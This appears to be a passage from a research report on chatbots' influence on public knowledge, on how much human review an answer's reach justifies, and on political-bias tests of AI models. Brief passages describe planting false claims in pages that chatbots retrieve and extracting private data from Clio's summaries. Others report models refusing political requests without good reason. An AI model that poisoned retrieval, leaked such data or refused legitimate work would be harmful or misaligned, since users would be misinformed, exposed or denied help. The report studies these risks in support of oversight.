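Without a discount on the AI, the public's picture was 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.22 when the AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes these distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, though 0.40 is more than four times 0.09. The damage was much smaller when people quickly noticed that unusual knowledge had become more valuable, or when the AI left out only the rarest ideas. Without new generations, the tails became thinner but the problem did not keep getting worse. Peterson presents the curve as a metaphor, so the simulation can show which conditions make collapse more likely but not how likely it is.

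Public knowledge could also shrink because people put less effort into learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* starts from the observation that people who work out a problem usually leave something behind for others, such as a published study or a forum answer, while people who get the solution from an AI leave nothing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this leads to collapse only under certain conditions, and probably won't where professional norms or curiosity keep people doing the work. Economists, for example, will presumably keep studying the minimum wage as long as they are paid to. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which people avoid collapse by relearning a subject after the AI fails them. That works less well for contested questions, because people seldom discover that the answer was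 wrong.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could lock a population into a false belief. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a chatbot that a higher minimum wage would ruin her business. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version repeats her opinion to her. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, and the company then trains on conversations in which she expresses that greater certainty.

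In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. The people never talk to each other, but they keep receiving new evidence. The AI counts each person's stated belief at a fraction λ₁ of its claimed reliability, and each person counts the AI's belief at a fraction λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, they become certain of something false, however much more evidence they see. With 100 people, this happens if both fractions are slightly above 0.1. The threshold would be tiny for a million users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The proof also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources, either of which could break the feedback loop between the AI and the people.

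Their evidence from real conversations is mixed. They examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year through another website. The range of moral, political and religious concepts narrowed over time in messages to GPT-4 but widened in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each time the website switched to a new version of a model, which fits the hypothesis, though the researchers can't say why. A narrower range of concepts also need not mean that opinions are more alike, because it only reflects which subjects people raise, and two users who argue opposite sides on abortion raise the same subject.

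The speed of retraining matters too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study people who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their acquaintances and with the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. In this theory, people reach a consensus with or without the AI, but the AI changes how close that consensus is to the truth. An AI that updates slowly can improve the consensus in a wide range of societies. One that updates very quickly cannot do so reliably, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced and amplifies whichever group already dominates the conversation.

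### One shared system, personal systems or several

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares shared chatbots with personalized ones, which would seem to be the obvious way to preserve differences. The paper is about writing style, but its mathematics can also illustrate opinions because it is a version of the averaging formula in which people never entirely give up their own preferences. Suppose that each person settles 30% of the way from their own preference to the chatbot's position. With the same starting figures as before and a chatbot fixed at 6, the average settles at 5.3 and the standard deviation at 1.75.

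If the company keeps retraining the chatbot on all its users equally, the chatbot's position drifts to 5 and the users' average returns to 5, but the standard deviation stays at 1.75, so retraining shifts the average without changing the spread. If the training data came mainly from enthusiasts whose preferences averaged 8, the chatbot would drift to 8 and raise the users' average to 5.9. When each person has a chatbot that learns mostly from that person, more of the differences between people remain. Qiu and colleagues object that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, in which each chatbot repeats its user's mistakes back as confirmation.

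Separate systems for different communities or subjects may be a better compromise. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every society their theory covers. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. With separate systems, an error about farm wages, for example, stays in the system that deals with farming.

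Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of language models with a single model. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models and had them write new text. Then they pooled and reshuffled that text, trained the models on it, and repeated the process ten times. At first the single model was best at predicting genuine Wikipedia text, because it had learned from all the data. Over the ten rounds as a whole, the group of four did best. The group of sixteen started badly but improved. Mixing in 10% of genuine text helped, though less than having several models did.

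These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and predicting Wikipedia text is a very different task from informing voters. The experiment also created variety by giving each model different text, whereas rival companies train on much of the same material. Still, it shows why competition may not protect variety. Using one model was the better choice in the first few rounds, and a company that has to release a product this year will judge it by its immediate performance.

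### Varying the answers on purpose

A company could also make one model give different people different answers. Suppose that researchers have three rival accounts of what a minimum wage does to jobs, with an 80%, 10% and 10% chance of being right. If all 120,000 people who ask in a week receive the likeliest account, the average number who get the right one is 96,000, but there is a 20% chance that nobody does. If the company hands out the accounts in proportion to their chances, at least 12,000 people are certain to get the right one, but the average falls to 79,200, so 16,800 more people are misinformed on average.

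That is a serious drawback, even if varying the answers keeps the truth in circulation. A single answer that gives all three accounts and how likely each one is would keep them all in circulation without misleading anyone. It would be longer, and many readers would remember only the first account, but varying the answers makes sense only where such an answer isn't practical. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, varying the answers would only spread error.

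Varying an answer does less harm when it can be slanted without being false. A model might put the case for a higher minimum wage first for a random half of its users and the case against it first for the rest. If the two orders moved readers 0.25 points in opposite directions, the average would stay at 5 and the standard deviation would barely rise, from 2.5 to 2.51. The choice has to be random, because an answer that varied with each user's politics would give people the arguments they already know.

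The two versions would also need to be equally persuasive, which is hard to arrange. In Frantzi's experiment, GPT-4o was much more persuasive on one side of the feminism question than the other, so giving each version to half the users would still have moved the average by 0.29 points.

Companies could also vary which considerations and studies an answer mentions. Peter and colleagues note that the information people find most easily influences which issues they consider important, and therefore which issues politicians take up. If every answer about the minimum wage discusses jobs and none mentions prices or staff turnover, people may keep disagreeing about jobs while the other subjects drop out of the debate. Rotating the material would prevent this without giving anyone a false claim, provided someone has checked all of it.

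## How much review effort a given reach justifies

How long a company should spend on such checking depends on its goal. If it wants to know how often its answers about the minimum wage are wrong, a hundredfold increase in reach adds almost no work. If it wants to guarantee that no more than, say, a thousand people get a wrong answer, the same increase takes a hundred times as much work. If it wants to reduce harm for as long as an hour of review prevents more harm than it costs, the extra work falls in between and may be a few dozen hours.

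### Measuring how often answers are wrong

Suppose reviewers draw n answers at random from those that people received about the minimum wage, and find errors in a share p of them. With 95% confidence, the true share lies within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of that result. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the reviewers need 1,825 of them to measure the rate to within one percentage point. Reach does not appear in the formula. A small correction applies when the sample is a noticeable part of the total, so 1,544 answers are enough for a reach of 10,000, and 1,798 for a reach of 120,000. The number never rises above 1,825, even for a billion readers.

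Factory inspectors work on the same principle. BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996), the British edition of an international standard, explains that what inspectors learn depends on the number of items they examine, not the percentage of the batch. Its tables still specify larger samples for larger batches. In one example, inspectors take 80 items from a batch of 900 and 125 from a batch of 1,800. For a batch of 50,000, the usual sample is at most 500.

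BSI gives three reasons for taking larger samples from larger batches. A wrong decision about a large batch costs more, a sample of 80 is affordable for a batch of 1,000 but not for a batch of 100, and inspectors find it hard to choose items at random when they take only a tiny share of the batch. The greater consequences of a wrong decision are also the main reason to put more effort into reviewing an answer that more people read.

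The standard warns against mixing products of different quality in one batch. In its example, 2.3% of one machine's products are defective and 10% of another's. If inspectors test each machine's batches separately, they accept about 60% of the batches, and 3.6% of the accepted products are defective. If the factory mixes the products first, the inspectors accept half the batches, and 6.15% of the accepted products are defective.

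Personalized answers create the same problem. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong for three-quarters of readers, and 14% are wrong for the rest, whose chat histories skew the answer. The overall error rate is 5%, and a single sample of all answers won't show that some readers are much worse off. Measuring each rate to within a point takes about 750 answers for the first group and 4,600 for the second. A widely read answer probably has more such versions, because its readers differ more in language and politics, so the number of answers to check can grow as the audience becomes more varied, though not simply because it is larger.

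### Balancing harm against the cost of review

A company that wants to reduce harm has to decide when further review stops being worth its cost. Let N be the reach, p the probability of an error before review, s the share of readers whom an error would mislead, and h the harm to each of them in dollars. Suppose that every hour of review removes the same proportion of the remaining error probability, at a rate k. After e hours at a cost of c dollars each, the expected harm plus the cost of review is

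N·s·h·p·exp(−k·e) + c·e

Another hour is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than c dollars of harm. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

k·N·s·h·p·exp(−k·e) = c

Solving for e gives

e = ln(k·N·s·h·p/c) / k

So the justified effort grows with the logarithm of reach. If k·N·s·h·p is less than c, the formula gives a negative number of hours. In that case even the first hour of review would cost more than it saved, so the best amount of review is none.

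For illustration, suppose that every 10 hours of review halves the remaining error probability, which makes k about 0.069. Suppose also that an hour of review costs $100, that 5% of answers are wrong before review, and that an error misleads 2% of its readers, which is within the range of the earlier estimates for slanted answers. Nobody has measured the harm to each misled reader, so for convenience assume it is $1.

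With these values, any review costs more than the harm it prevents when the reach is below about 1.4 million. For the 120,000 people who ask about the minimum wage in a week, the expected harm is $120, and the first hour of review would prevent about $8 of it. A reach of six million justifies 21 hours, 100 million justifies about 61, and a billion justifies about 94. Each further doubling of reach adds 10 hours, the time needed to halve the error probability and bring the expected harm back to where it was.

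The company should therefore stop when about $1,443 of expected harm remains (c divided by k), whether the reach is ten million or a billion. At $1 of harm per person misled, that is 1,443 people on average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reached a similar result for office workers who check an AI's drafts. A worker who checks sensibly lets errors through at the same rate however good the AI is, until the AI is good enough that the worker should not check at all. Lijo traces the mathematics to Koopman's work on searching for hidden objects, published in 1946 and 1957. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same logarithm and threshold. Both works are about how checking should change with the risk of an error, but in the formula a tenfold increase in reach has the same effect as a tenfold increase in risk.

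Reach has to include everyone who receives the reviewed answer while it stays in use. If 120,000 new people ask every week and the answer doesn't change, reach passes the threshold after 12 weeks, and a full year of readers justifies 21 hours of review. If the company replaces the model every three months and has to start the review again, the question justifies almost no review. Reusing earlier work, such as a list of the good studies and the common mistakes, could therefore matter more than adding hours.

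### When the company guesses wrong or does not pay for the harm

Underestimating the harm is more costly than overestimating it. Suppose an answer reaches 100 million people, and the company puts the harm per misled reader at 10 cents when it is $1. The company does 28 hours of review instead of 61, which saves $3,300 but allows another $13,000 of harm, a net loss of about $9,700. If it puts the harm at $10 instead, it does 94 hours, which costs an extra $3,300 and prevents another $1,300 of harm, a net loss of $2,000. Because the harm is so uncertain, the company has a reason to choose the higher of two plausible figures.

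Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer underestimates the risk, using one AI model to check another's drafts of short financial reports. The reviewer could look up any of nine lines in the companies' accounts. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the reports. The reviewer also tended to check either everything or nothing, although the theory called for something in between. The experiment used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it may not show how people would behave.

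The formula also counts harm to readers, while the company pays for the review. If only 1% of the harm comes back to the company, for example through lost customers, its own threshold for review rises from 1.4 million readers to 144 million. It would do no review for an answer that reaches 100 million people, and only 28 hours for one that reaches a billion. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves a standard result for employees who check AI output. An employee who cares only about money will check as much as society would want if the expected fine equals the damage to others. An auditor who catches one error in ten would therefore have to set the fine at ten times the damage. This is hard for a slanted answer, because people would first have to agree on what the damage was.

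The cost of an hour of review can change too. In the week before an election, the reach of many political questions rises at once, so a reviewer who works on one delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that busy reviewers should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In one of their examples, the error risk that justifies a check rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common. If the rush raises the real cost of an hour from $100 to $300, an answer with a reach of six million justifies 5 hours instead of 21. A company can foresee most elections, so it could do this work months earlier, when an hour costs less.

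### When each improvement takes longer than the last

Review may not halve the error every 10 hours indefinitely. A reviewer finds the obvious mistakes quickly and may need far longer for a subtle one. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied how much a firm should spend on protecting its data, and one of their formulas for the chance of a security breach falls as a power of spending. Applied to review, the remaining error probability is

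p / (1 + a·e)^b

where a and b describe how productive the hours are. The best amount of review is then

e = ((a·b·N·s·h·p/c)^(1/(b + 1)) − 1) / a

If a is 0.1 and b is 1, the first 10 hours still halve the error, but the next halving takes 20 hours and the one after that takes 40. The table compares the two assumptions, with all other values unchanged.

| Reach | Hours if every halving takes 10 hours | People still misled | Hours if each halving takes twice as long as the last | People still misled |
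|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 28 | 1,400 | 22 | 3,200 |
| 100 million | 61 | 1,400 | 90 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 94 | 1,400 | 306 | 32,000 |

When each improvement takes longer than the last, the justified effort and the number of people still misled both eventually grow with the square root of reach. Effort still grows more slowly than reach, as it would for any positive b. But at a billion readers, the choice of formula changes the justified effort more than threefold.

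There is little evidence about which formula fits review. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32% of wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This fits the exponential formula better than a straight line, but each result comes from only 25 drafts. Nine lookups also covered everything there was to check, whereas nobody can look up every study and argument about the minimum wage. Lijo also shows that the logarithmic rule fails under some other plausible patterns of detection.

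Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of formulas, a firm should never spend more on extra protection than about 37% of the loss it would expect without it. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents this as a benchmark for executives. The exponential formula for review has the same limit, but the review that a popular answer justifies costs far less. At a reach of 100 million, the 61 hours cost $6,100, about 6% of the $100,000 of expected harm, and at a billion the share is below 1%. A company that budgeted a fixed percentage of the expected harm would therefore spend too much on its most popular answers or too little on the others.

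The threshold of 1.4 million readers assumes that review has no start-up costs, but it usually has some. If an economist must read for 20 hours before she can find any errors, the threshold rises to about 5.3 million. At that point the justified effort jumps from zero to 39 hours, 20 of reading and 19 of checking, because a review of only a few hours would find no errors. A company could lower the threshold by hiring someone who already knows the subject.

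### Errors that review cannot remove

On a contested question, some faults may remain after any amount of review, because the published studies share a flaw or reviewers cannot agree on what is slanted. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for this with a floor, a part of the error probability that review cannot reduce.

Suppose that 2 of the original 5 percentage points lie below the floor. Review can reduce only the other 3, so a reach of 100 million justifies 54 hours of review instead of 61. The effort falls only slightly, but the average number of people still misled rises from 1,400 to 41,400. At a billion readers, the company should do 87 hours of review and would still expect to mislead about 401,000 people.

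Once review has removed the errors it can, money may be better spent elsewhere. With 100 million readers, the errors below the floor do $40,000 of expected harm, so it would be worth spending up to that much on something that removed them, such as a new study. Telling readers that the evidence is weak could reduce s, the share who are misled, without removing the error. Gordon and Loeb similarly argue that data with many ways to leak may be so hard to protect that a firm does better to spend its money protecting something less exposed.

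### Keeping the number of wrong answers below a limit

A company that promises to give a wrong answer to no more than M of N people needs evidence that its error rate is at most M/N. Suppose its reviewers sample n exposures and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

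Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. For the company, 3/n must be no higher than M/N, so it needs about

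n = 3N/M

clean answers. The sample grows in direct proportion to reach. The table sets M at 1,000 and compares this promise with the other two goals.

| Reach | Answers needed to measure an error rate of 5% to within one point | Hours of review that balance harm and cost | Clean answers needed to limit wrong ones to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 1,798 | 0 | 360 |
| 6 million | 1,825 | 21 | 18,000 |
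| 100 million | 1,825 | 61 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,825 | 94 | 3 million |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each answer, 300,000 answers take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve people working for a year. The promise requires less review if it covers only readers who are actually misled. If s is 2%, the sample for 100 million readers falls to 6,000 answers, but it still grows in proportion to reach.

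These figures are minimums because they assume the sample contains no errors. If it contains one, the company needs to review about 4.7N/M answers instead of 3N/M. A model with half the permitted error rate would produce an error-free sample of 3N/M answers only 22% of the time. Its error rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit to do so 95% of the time.

Reviewers may also miss errors. If an economist wrongly believes that no study has found job losses, she will approve that claim in all 300,000 answers, so the larger sample will not help. A large sample is useful for finding mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, for instance with an unusual wording. A mistake in the usual answer will appear in the first few answers, but reviewers need the time and knowledge to recognize it.

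A company may need to review fewer answers if it already has relevant evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes how to combine a clean sample with earlier knowledge. For example, if tests of the previous version were worth 200,000 clean answers, another 100,000 might be enough, provided the new version behaves like the old one. A company can also review fewer answers if it wants to limit the total error across many questions. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when several of its results are added together. If a company reviews n answers to each of a hundred questions and finds no errors, the sum of the hundred error rates is below about 3/n, whereas adding the separate limits would give 300/n.

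Forecasting might replace some of the sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that companies typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before it answers billions. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a bad output, even if the model's reply was harmless. They then fitted a line to how the ten highest probabilities rose with the number of queries, and extended it to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Their tests covered behaviour such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, and nobody has shown that the method works for factual errors. A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can help a company decide where to look, but it is too imprecise to support a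 promise about a thousand people.

To justify skipping review because its answers are already good, a company needs to check a sample of answers that grows with reach, even if it only wants to balance harm and cost. At 100 million readers, review is worth its cost unless the error probability is below 0.07%, and showing that it is this low takes about 4,200 sampled answers with no errors. At a billion readers, it takes 42,000.

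### Arguments against scaling review by reach

A rarely asked question can deserve more review than a popular one. An answer that reaches 10,000 people and would cost each misled reader $1,000 if wrong justifies 28 hours of review, the same as one that reaches ten million people and would cost each misled reader $1. The formula multiplies reach by the harm per person, the error probability and the share misled, so companies should rank questions by the product of all four.

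Regulators already combine reach and severity in this way. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, has ranked drug factories by risk since the 2005 fiscal year to choose which ones to inspect routinely. The ranking is based on how many patients are exposed to a factory's products, how risky the products are and how well the factory has followed the rules, according to FDAnews' *Site Compliance History Key to FDA Surveillance Inspection Priorities*. Factory standards also require more checking for serious defects. In one of BSI's examples, inspectors examine 50 items for minor defects and 200 for major ones, because they tolerate major defects only about a quarter as often. A chatbot company can count its readers but can only guess at the harm, so it may be tempted to rank questions by reach alone.

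A second objection is that popular answers need less review because more outsiders check them. Outside scrutiny that halves the error probability saves the company 10 hours. But outsiders would remove the need for extra review only if they halved that probability again every time reach doubled. That may happen with a popular encyclopedia page, but other people seldom see a private chat. Popularity does still help the company find errors. If one in 10,000 readers of a wrong answer reports it, an error that reaches 100 million people brings in 10,000 reports, compared with 12 for one that reaches 120,000. But the reports arrive only after people have read the answer, and readers who believe it have no reason to send one.

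Harm may also grow faster than reach, for example when many voters get the same wrong answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a similar effect in AI agents, where one unreviewed mistake can spread through other unreviewed actions. In its example, the harm from a single action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so review would never be worthwhile if mistakes didn't spread. Because they do, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual, and its numbers are not estimates from real agents.

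Harm of this kind justifies much more review, though the effort still doesn't grow in proportion to reach. If harm grew with the square of reach above the threshold of 1.4 million readers, the justified effort would rise from 61 hours to 122 for 100 million readers, and from 94 to 189 for a billion. Or suppose six million people ask about the minimum wage before a vote, and a wrong answer would change the result and cost the public $10 million. The justified effort would rise from 21 hours to 84, or to 53 if the wrong answer had only a one in ten chance of changing the result.

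These calculations treat a 5% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $500,000. Gordon and Loeb warn that this is unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which most people would pay extra to avoid, and their model excludes such losses. A company that considered a wrongly decided vote catastrophic would do more review than the formula recommends, or would set a limit as in the previous calculation and accept the cost.

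People can also exploit a fixed threshold. Someone planting a false claim on web pages that chatbots retrieve could choose a question with a million readers, knowing that nobody would check the answer. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random for this reason, while still giving more attention to the riskiest cases. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how an auditor should set the chances of an audit when the people being audited respond strategically. Random checks would require a chatbot company to spend some review hours on answers that the formula would skip.

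At 100 million readers, 61 hours of review cost about six thousandths of a cent per reader. This low cost is a real advantage of shared answers, though it does not justify unlimited review, since the hundredth hour would still cost more than the harm it prevented. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from one algorithm, and under the formula, something similar seems to hold for errors. Suppose a hundred newspaper columnists have a million readers each and the same 5% chance of error. None of them has enough readers to justify any review, so together they would mislead 100,000 people on average. One shared answer for all 100 million readers would justify 61 hours of review and mislead 1,400 people on average.

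Personalization reduces this advantage. If the shared answer comes in four versions with 25 million readers each, and reviewers have to check each version separately, the justified effort is 41 hours per version, or 165 in total. About 5,800 people are still misled.

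## Choosing, checking and correcting the answers

Before a company reviews any answers, it has to find out what people are asking so that it can choose which answers to check. The only full record is in users' conversations, and most users would object to strangers reading theirs.

### Finding the questions

Anthropic uses language models to read the conversations. In the system that *Clio* (2024) describes, one model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, its language and the number of turns. The system turns the topic notes into embeddings, groups conversations with similar embeddings, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can then start from a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to a narrow one such as dark comedies. Embeddings tend to score contradictory statements as similar, which helps here because people who want a higher minimum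 wage and people who want none end up in the same group.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains how Clio tries to protect privacy. The first model has instructions to leave out personal details, the program discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example), and another model grades each group's summary for identifying details. The paper is about how to extract private information from such summaries despite these steps, so the protection has limits. Discarding small groups also means that reviewers will not see a question that only 30 people asked, however dangerous a wrong answer to it would be.

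A group's exposures are the number of answers in it, and its reach is the number of accounts that received them. For most questions, past counts predict future ones reasonably well once the company adjusts them for events it can foresee.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to pick answers at random from all those that people received. An answer with a million exposures is then a hundred times as likely to be picked as one with ten thousand, so the share of wrong answers in the sample estimates the share of exposures that were wrong. Picking questions at random would instead estimate the share of questions answered wrongly, which can be very different. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, one with 91,000 exposures and nine with 1,000 each, and gets only the popular one wrong. It answered 10% of the questions wrongly, but 91% of the exposures were wrong.

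YouTube has reviewers check a sample of what people watch, and publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimated this rate at 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views for the last quarter of 2020. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often answers contained disallowed content in a sample that resembled real traffic, with identifying details removed. This is in effect a rate per exposure, but it covers banned material such as harassment, not errors or slant.

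A sample like this will usually miss rare questions. If reviewers draw 10,000 answers from 100 million exposures, a question with 10,000 exposures will come up once on average and has a 37% chance of not coming up at all. Yet an error in a rare answer, such as one about a drug overdose, may matter more than an error in a popular one. Fact-checkers, who face a similar choice, look for claims that are spreading widely but also check obscure ones that could injure somebody, such as a fake cancer cure. They may leave a harmless falsehood alone because a rebuttal would give it new readers.

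The company should reserve part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions where an error would be severe. Clio-style groups cannot supply all of these questions. Doctors, lawyers and economists can suggest some from experience, and user complaints can add others.

The rest of the sample can also be more efficient than a purely random one. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample among groups. If every answer takes the same time to check, the most precise overall estimate comes from giving group h a sample of

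n_h = n × N_h·S_h / Σ N_i·S_i

Here n is the size of the whole sample, N_h is the number of exposures in the group, and S_h is the standard deviation of what the reviewers measure within it. If they only record whether an answer contains an error, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. A group therefore gets more of the sample if it is larger or if its answers vary more.

Suppose the question about the minimum wage has 120,000 exposures in a week, split among three groups, and reviewers can check 1,000 answers.

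| Group | Exposures | Error rate | Sample in proportion to exposures | Sample under Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat history that affects the answer | 90,000 | 2% | 750 | 559 |
| Chat history that tilts the answer | 24,000 | 10% | 200 | 319 |
| Question in a less common language | 6,000 | 30% | 50 | 122 |

The overall error rate is 5%. The proportional sample measures it to within 1.29 percentage points and Neyman's sample to within 1.16. The gain is modest, but a proportional sample would need about 1,220 answers to match it. Neyman's sample helps more with the smallest group, measuring its error rate to within 8 points instead of 13.

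Neyman's sample includes extra answers from the worst groups, so it would contain about 80 errors in 1,000 answers, or 8%. To recover the true rate of 5%, reviewers have to weight each answer by one divided by its chance of selection. They also need a small trial sample first, because they do not know the error rates in advance.

The same rule can account for severity. If the company wants to estimate total harm, and an error does ten times as much harm in the third group as in the others, it multiplies that group's S by ten. Then 581 of the 1,000 answers would come from that group, the 6,000 people who asked in a less common language.

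### Four checks on one answer

Suppose the sample includes this reply to someone who asked whether her city should adopt a $20 minimum wage: "Studies find that raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment. A $20 minimum would help thousands of families pay their rent, though business groups oppose it."

A reviewer can check the first sentence against the research. It is false, because some studies find job losses. "Most studies of moderate increases find little or no job loss" would be easier to defend.

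Even after that correction, the answer doesn't mention that the effect depends on local wages, or that a $20 minimum may be a far larger increase than those economists have studied. Omissions are hard to notice, so reviewers should list what a good answer needs to contain before they read the model's. They should also check for the narrowness that Kirsten and colleagues measured, since a reviewer who looks only for false claims would keep approving answers that cite the same two studies.

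The reply's framing also favours one side. It describes the benefit through families who struggle with rent, but presents job losses only as a complaint from business groups, although independent economists have found them too. The reviewer can test the framing by writing a reversed version, in which restaurant workers lose their jobs and "union groups" support the increase. If she would object to that version, she should object to the original.

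For the last check, the reviewer asks the model for one essay in favour of a $20 minimum wage and another against it, then compares their length, evidence and caveats. If the first cites five studies and the second opens with an apology, the model treats the two sides unequally, even if neither essay contains a false claim. She should also ask the model whether the city should *keep* a $20 minimum, since chatbots tend to favour existing policies.

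A company can leave the checking of some facts to a specialist. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT shows American users voting deadlines and locations from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles them with election officials and monitors changes. This suits facts with an official record, but no office keeps one for the employment effects of a minimum wage.

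### The companies' own tests for political bias

Two developers published tests for political slant in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It checked whether an answer dismissed the user's viewpoint, amplified the user's political language, stated opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully than the other, or refused to answer without good reason.

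The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the strongest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a small positive score isn't necessarily a fault.

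OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most answers are about recipes, code and other subjects that leave no room for political bias. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased, and if one in a thousand were, up to 10% could be. The test left out answers that rely on a web search.

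Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used the essay test above on a large scale, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped equally well with both requests, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

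Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison is not perfectly fair because Anthropic tested some models with their system prompts and others without. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in only 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore score well for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when users ask for an essay, but most people who ask about the minimum wage will see only one answer.

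Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt and refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user. OpenAI's election page, updated on October 20, 2026, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

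Neither test would reliably catch the false first sentence in the reply about the $20 minimum. Both measure unequal treatment, so a model could pass while making equally serious mistakes for each side. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI that did check facts. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is so much higher than OpenAI's 0.01% largely because it covers only answers about elections and counts any of three faults, while OpenAI's covers answers on every subject and counts one kind of fault.

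### What readers and outsiders see

Another way to measure slant is to ask readers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. One question was whether the minimum wage should be significantly increased or stay at its current level, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

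On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left slant in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them.

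The agreement between parties suggests that slant is more than a complaint from people who dislike the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answers were wrong. Hall told Harrison that what people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct, and vice versa. An answer that gave equal space to both sides of a settled question might please everybody and misinform them. Hall also warned that a neutral tone can reinforce the status quo.

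Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a third approach, used in the months before Sweden's election. Researchers had six models carry out 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, then compared them with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

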